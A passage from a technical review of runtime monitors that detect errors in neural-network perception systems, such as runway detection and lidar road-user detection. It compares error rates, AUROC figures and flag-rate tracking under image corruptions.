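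Together, the three monitors discarded 40.8% of the images and removed 48% of the errors, only slightly more than the 41% that discarding as many images at random would remove. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches. However, the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three, compared with 18.1% when the box monitor was used alone. Adding the other two monitors lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points and discarded another 30% of the images.

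In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the images in five ways at three strengths. The check on image statistics reacted strongly to most corruptions, but it didn't distinguish the corrupted images the detector got wrong from those it got right. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of the images and caught 76% of the errors. At the highest brightness, it rejected every image and therefore caught every error.

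The boxes behaved more strangely. This table covers the strongest version of each corruption, again calculated from the published shares:

| Images | Detector's error rate | Flagged by boxes | Error rate among flagged | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |
| Fog | 29% | 17.0% | 47% | 26% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 18.7% | 44% | 40% |
| Brightness | 61% | 30.2% | 68% | 57% |
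| Defocus blur | 62% | 28.4% | 46% | 68% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 13.2% | 36% | 89% |

With heavy noise, the detector was right about 64% of the flagged images and only 11% of the others. The likely reason is that this monitor checks the activations that belong to each runway the detector reports. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector reports nothing, so the monitor has nothing to check and raises no alarm. Monitors of this kind can't flag an object that the detector has missed.

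### Monitors trained on errors

To find errors, a team can train the monitor on examples of errors. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this in *TRIM* for a network that finds road users in laser scans from a car. They counted a frame as an error if the network missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. This happened in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

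The monitor reads whole layers, so it has activations to examine even when the network reports no object. For each channel at three points in the network, it records the average, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A second, small network learns from 22,507 labelled training frames, 3,040 of them with errors, to predict whether the current frame contains a missed object.

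They also tested a novelty score on the same 3,200 numbers, using the distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames. This makes the study an unusually direct comparison between looking for novelty and looking for errors:

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to error-free frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained on errors, one frame | 0.679 | 83% |
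| Trained on errors, four frames | 0.692 | 83% |
| Trained on errors, four frames, two earlier layers only | 0.704 | 76% |

Novelty helps somewhat in predicting errors, but training the monitor on labelled errors improves its predictions more than giving it four frames instead of one. Confidence predicts errors worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score.

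Even the best result is weak. At the setting that catches 95% of errors, the monitor flags about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of the flagged frames contain a miss. Only 3.6% of the unflagged frames contain a miss, but they make up just a fifth of the total. At a setting that catches half of the errors, the false alarm rate falls to 24%, and about 11% of the unflagged frames contain a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as one signal among several, not as a safeguard by itself.

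The study trained and tested its monitor on scenes from the same dataset. A monitor that has learned what past errors look like might do worse under new conditions, where errors could have other causes. The study doesn't test this.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) describes a monitor that treats the activations in successive layers as signals, breaks them down into frequencies and other statistics, and trains a small network on errors. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting misclassified images, compared with 0.505 for softmax confidence.

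There are several reasons to doubt this result. The average covers three training runs that scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of the three learned nothing. The errors used for training and evaluation both came from the validation set, and the paper doesn't describe keeping them separate, so the monitor may have memorized some of the errors it was tested on. The baseline is also suspicious, since Ji and colleagues got 0.895 from softmax confidence with the same kind of network and dataset.

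The frequency analysis seems to contribute little. The measure that gives the theory its name, the change in frequencies from one layer to the next, was only 1.9% higher for errors than for correct answers. If both groups follow bell curves, that difference gives an AUROC of about 0.54. Removing one frequency component raised the score from 0.909 to 0.958 in the run that Arunan analysed, though the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

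### The share of inputs flagged over time

A monitor that is unreliable on single inputs can still show that conditions have changed. Guérin and colleagues mention that a team could look for a drop in performance by tracking the share of consecutive inputs that are flagged, but they don't test the idea. The landing study wasn't designed to test it either, but its figures allow a rough check.

The boxes flagged 10.6% of the original images and between 12.6% and 30.2% of the corrupted ones, depending on the corruption and its strength. The detector's error rate also rose for all fifteen combinations of corruption and strength. For the brightest images, about 22 would be enough for the expected rise in the flag rate to exceed three standard deviations of chance variation. Heavy noise raised the flag rate to only 13.2%, so about 1,300 images would be needed to reach the same threshold. Both estimates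 assume that the images are independent, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

The check on image statistics was often far more sensitive than the boxes. Its flag rate rose from 19% to 81% with the mildest increase in brightness. But with medium frosted blur it stayed at 19%, although the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39%. The boxes' flag rate rose to 17% with that blur. Tracking both flag rates is therefore more useful for noticing a change than the results on single images suggest.

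The flag rate doesn't show how much accuracy the network has lost. Suppose a team assumes that the error rates from the original images still hold, with 38% errors among flagged images and 18% among the rest. If the monitor flags a share p of the new images, the estimated error rate is

0.38p + 0.18(1 − p).

For heavy noise the formula gives 21%, but the true rate was 82%. For the highest brightness it gives 24%, but the true rate was 61%. The estimate is too low because the formula holds the error rate among unflagged images fixed, and the corruption raised it. Judging the damage by the alarms alone can also overstate it. The check on image statistics flagged 99.8% of the images with mild noise, but the detector still handled 68% of them correctly.

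After a marked rise in the flag rate, a team therefore can't assume that the old test result still holds for unflagged images. The runway detector was wrong on about 18% of the original images that the boxes accepted, and on about 89% of the images they accepted under heavy noise. The team needs to label some of the new images, including unflagged ones, and a small sample may be enough to reveal a severe loss of accuracy. In 20 randomly chosen images, the detector would make about 4 errors under the original conditions and about 16 under heavy noise.
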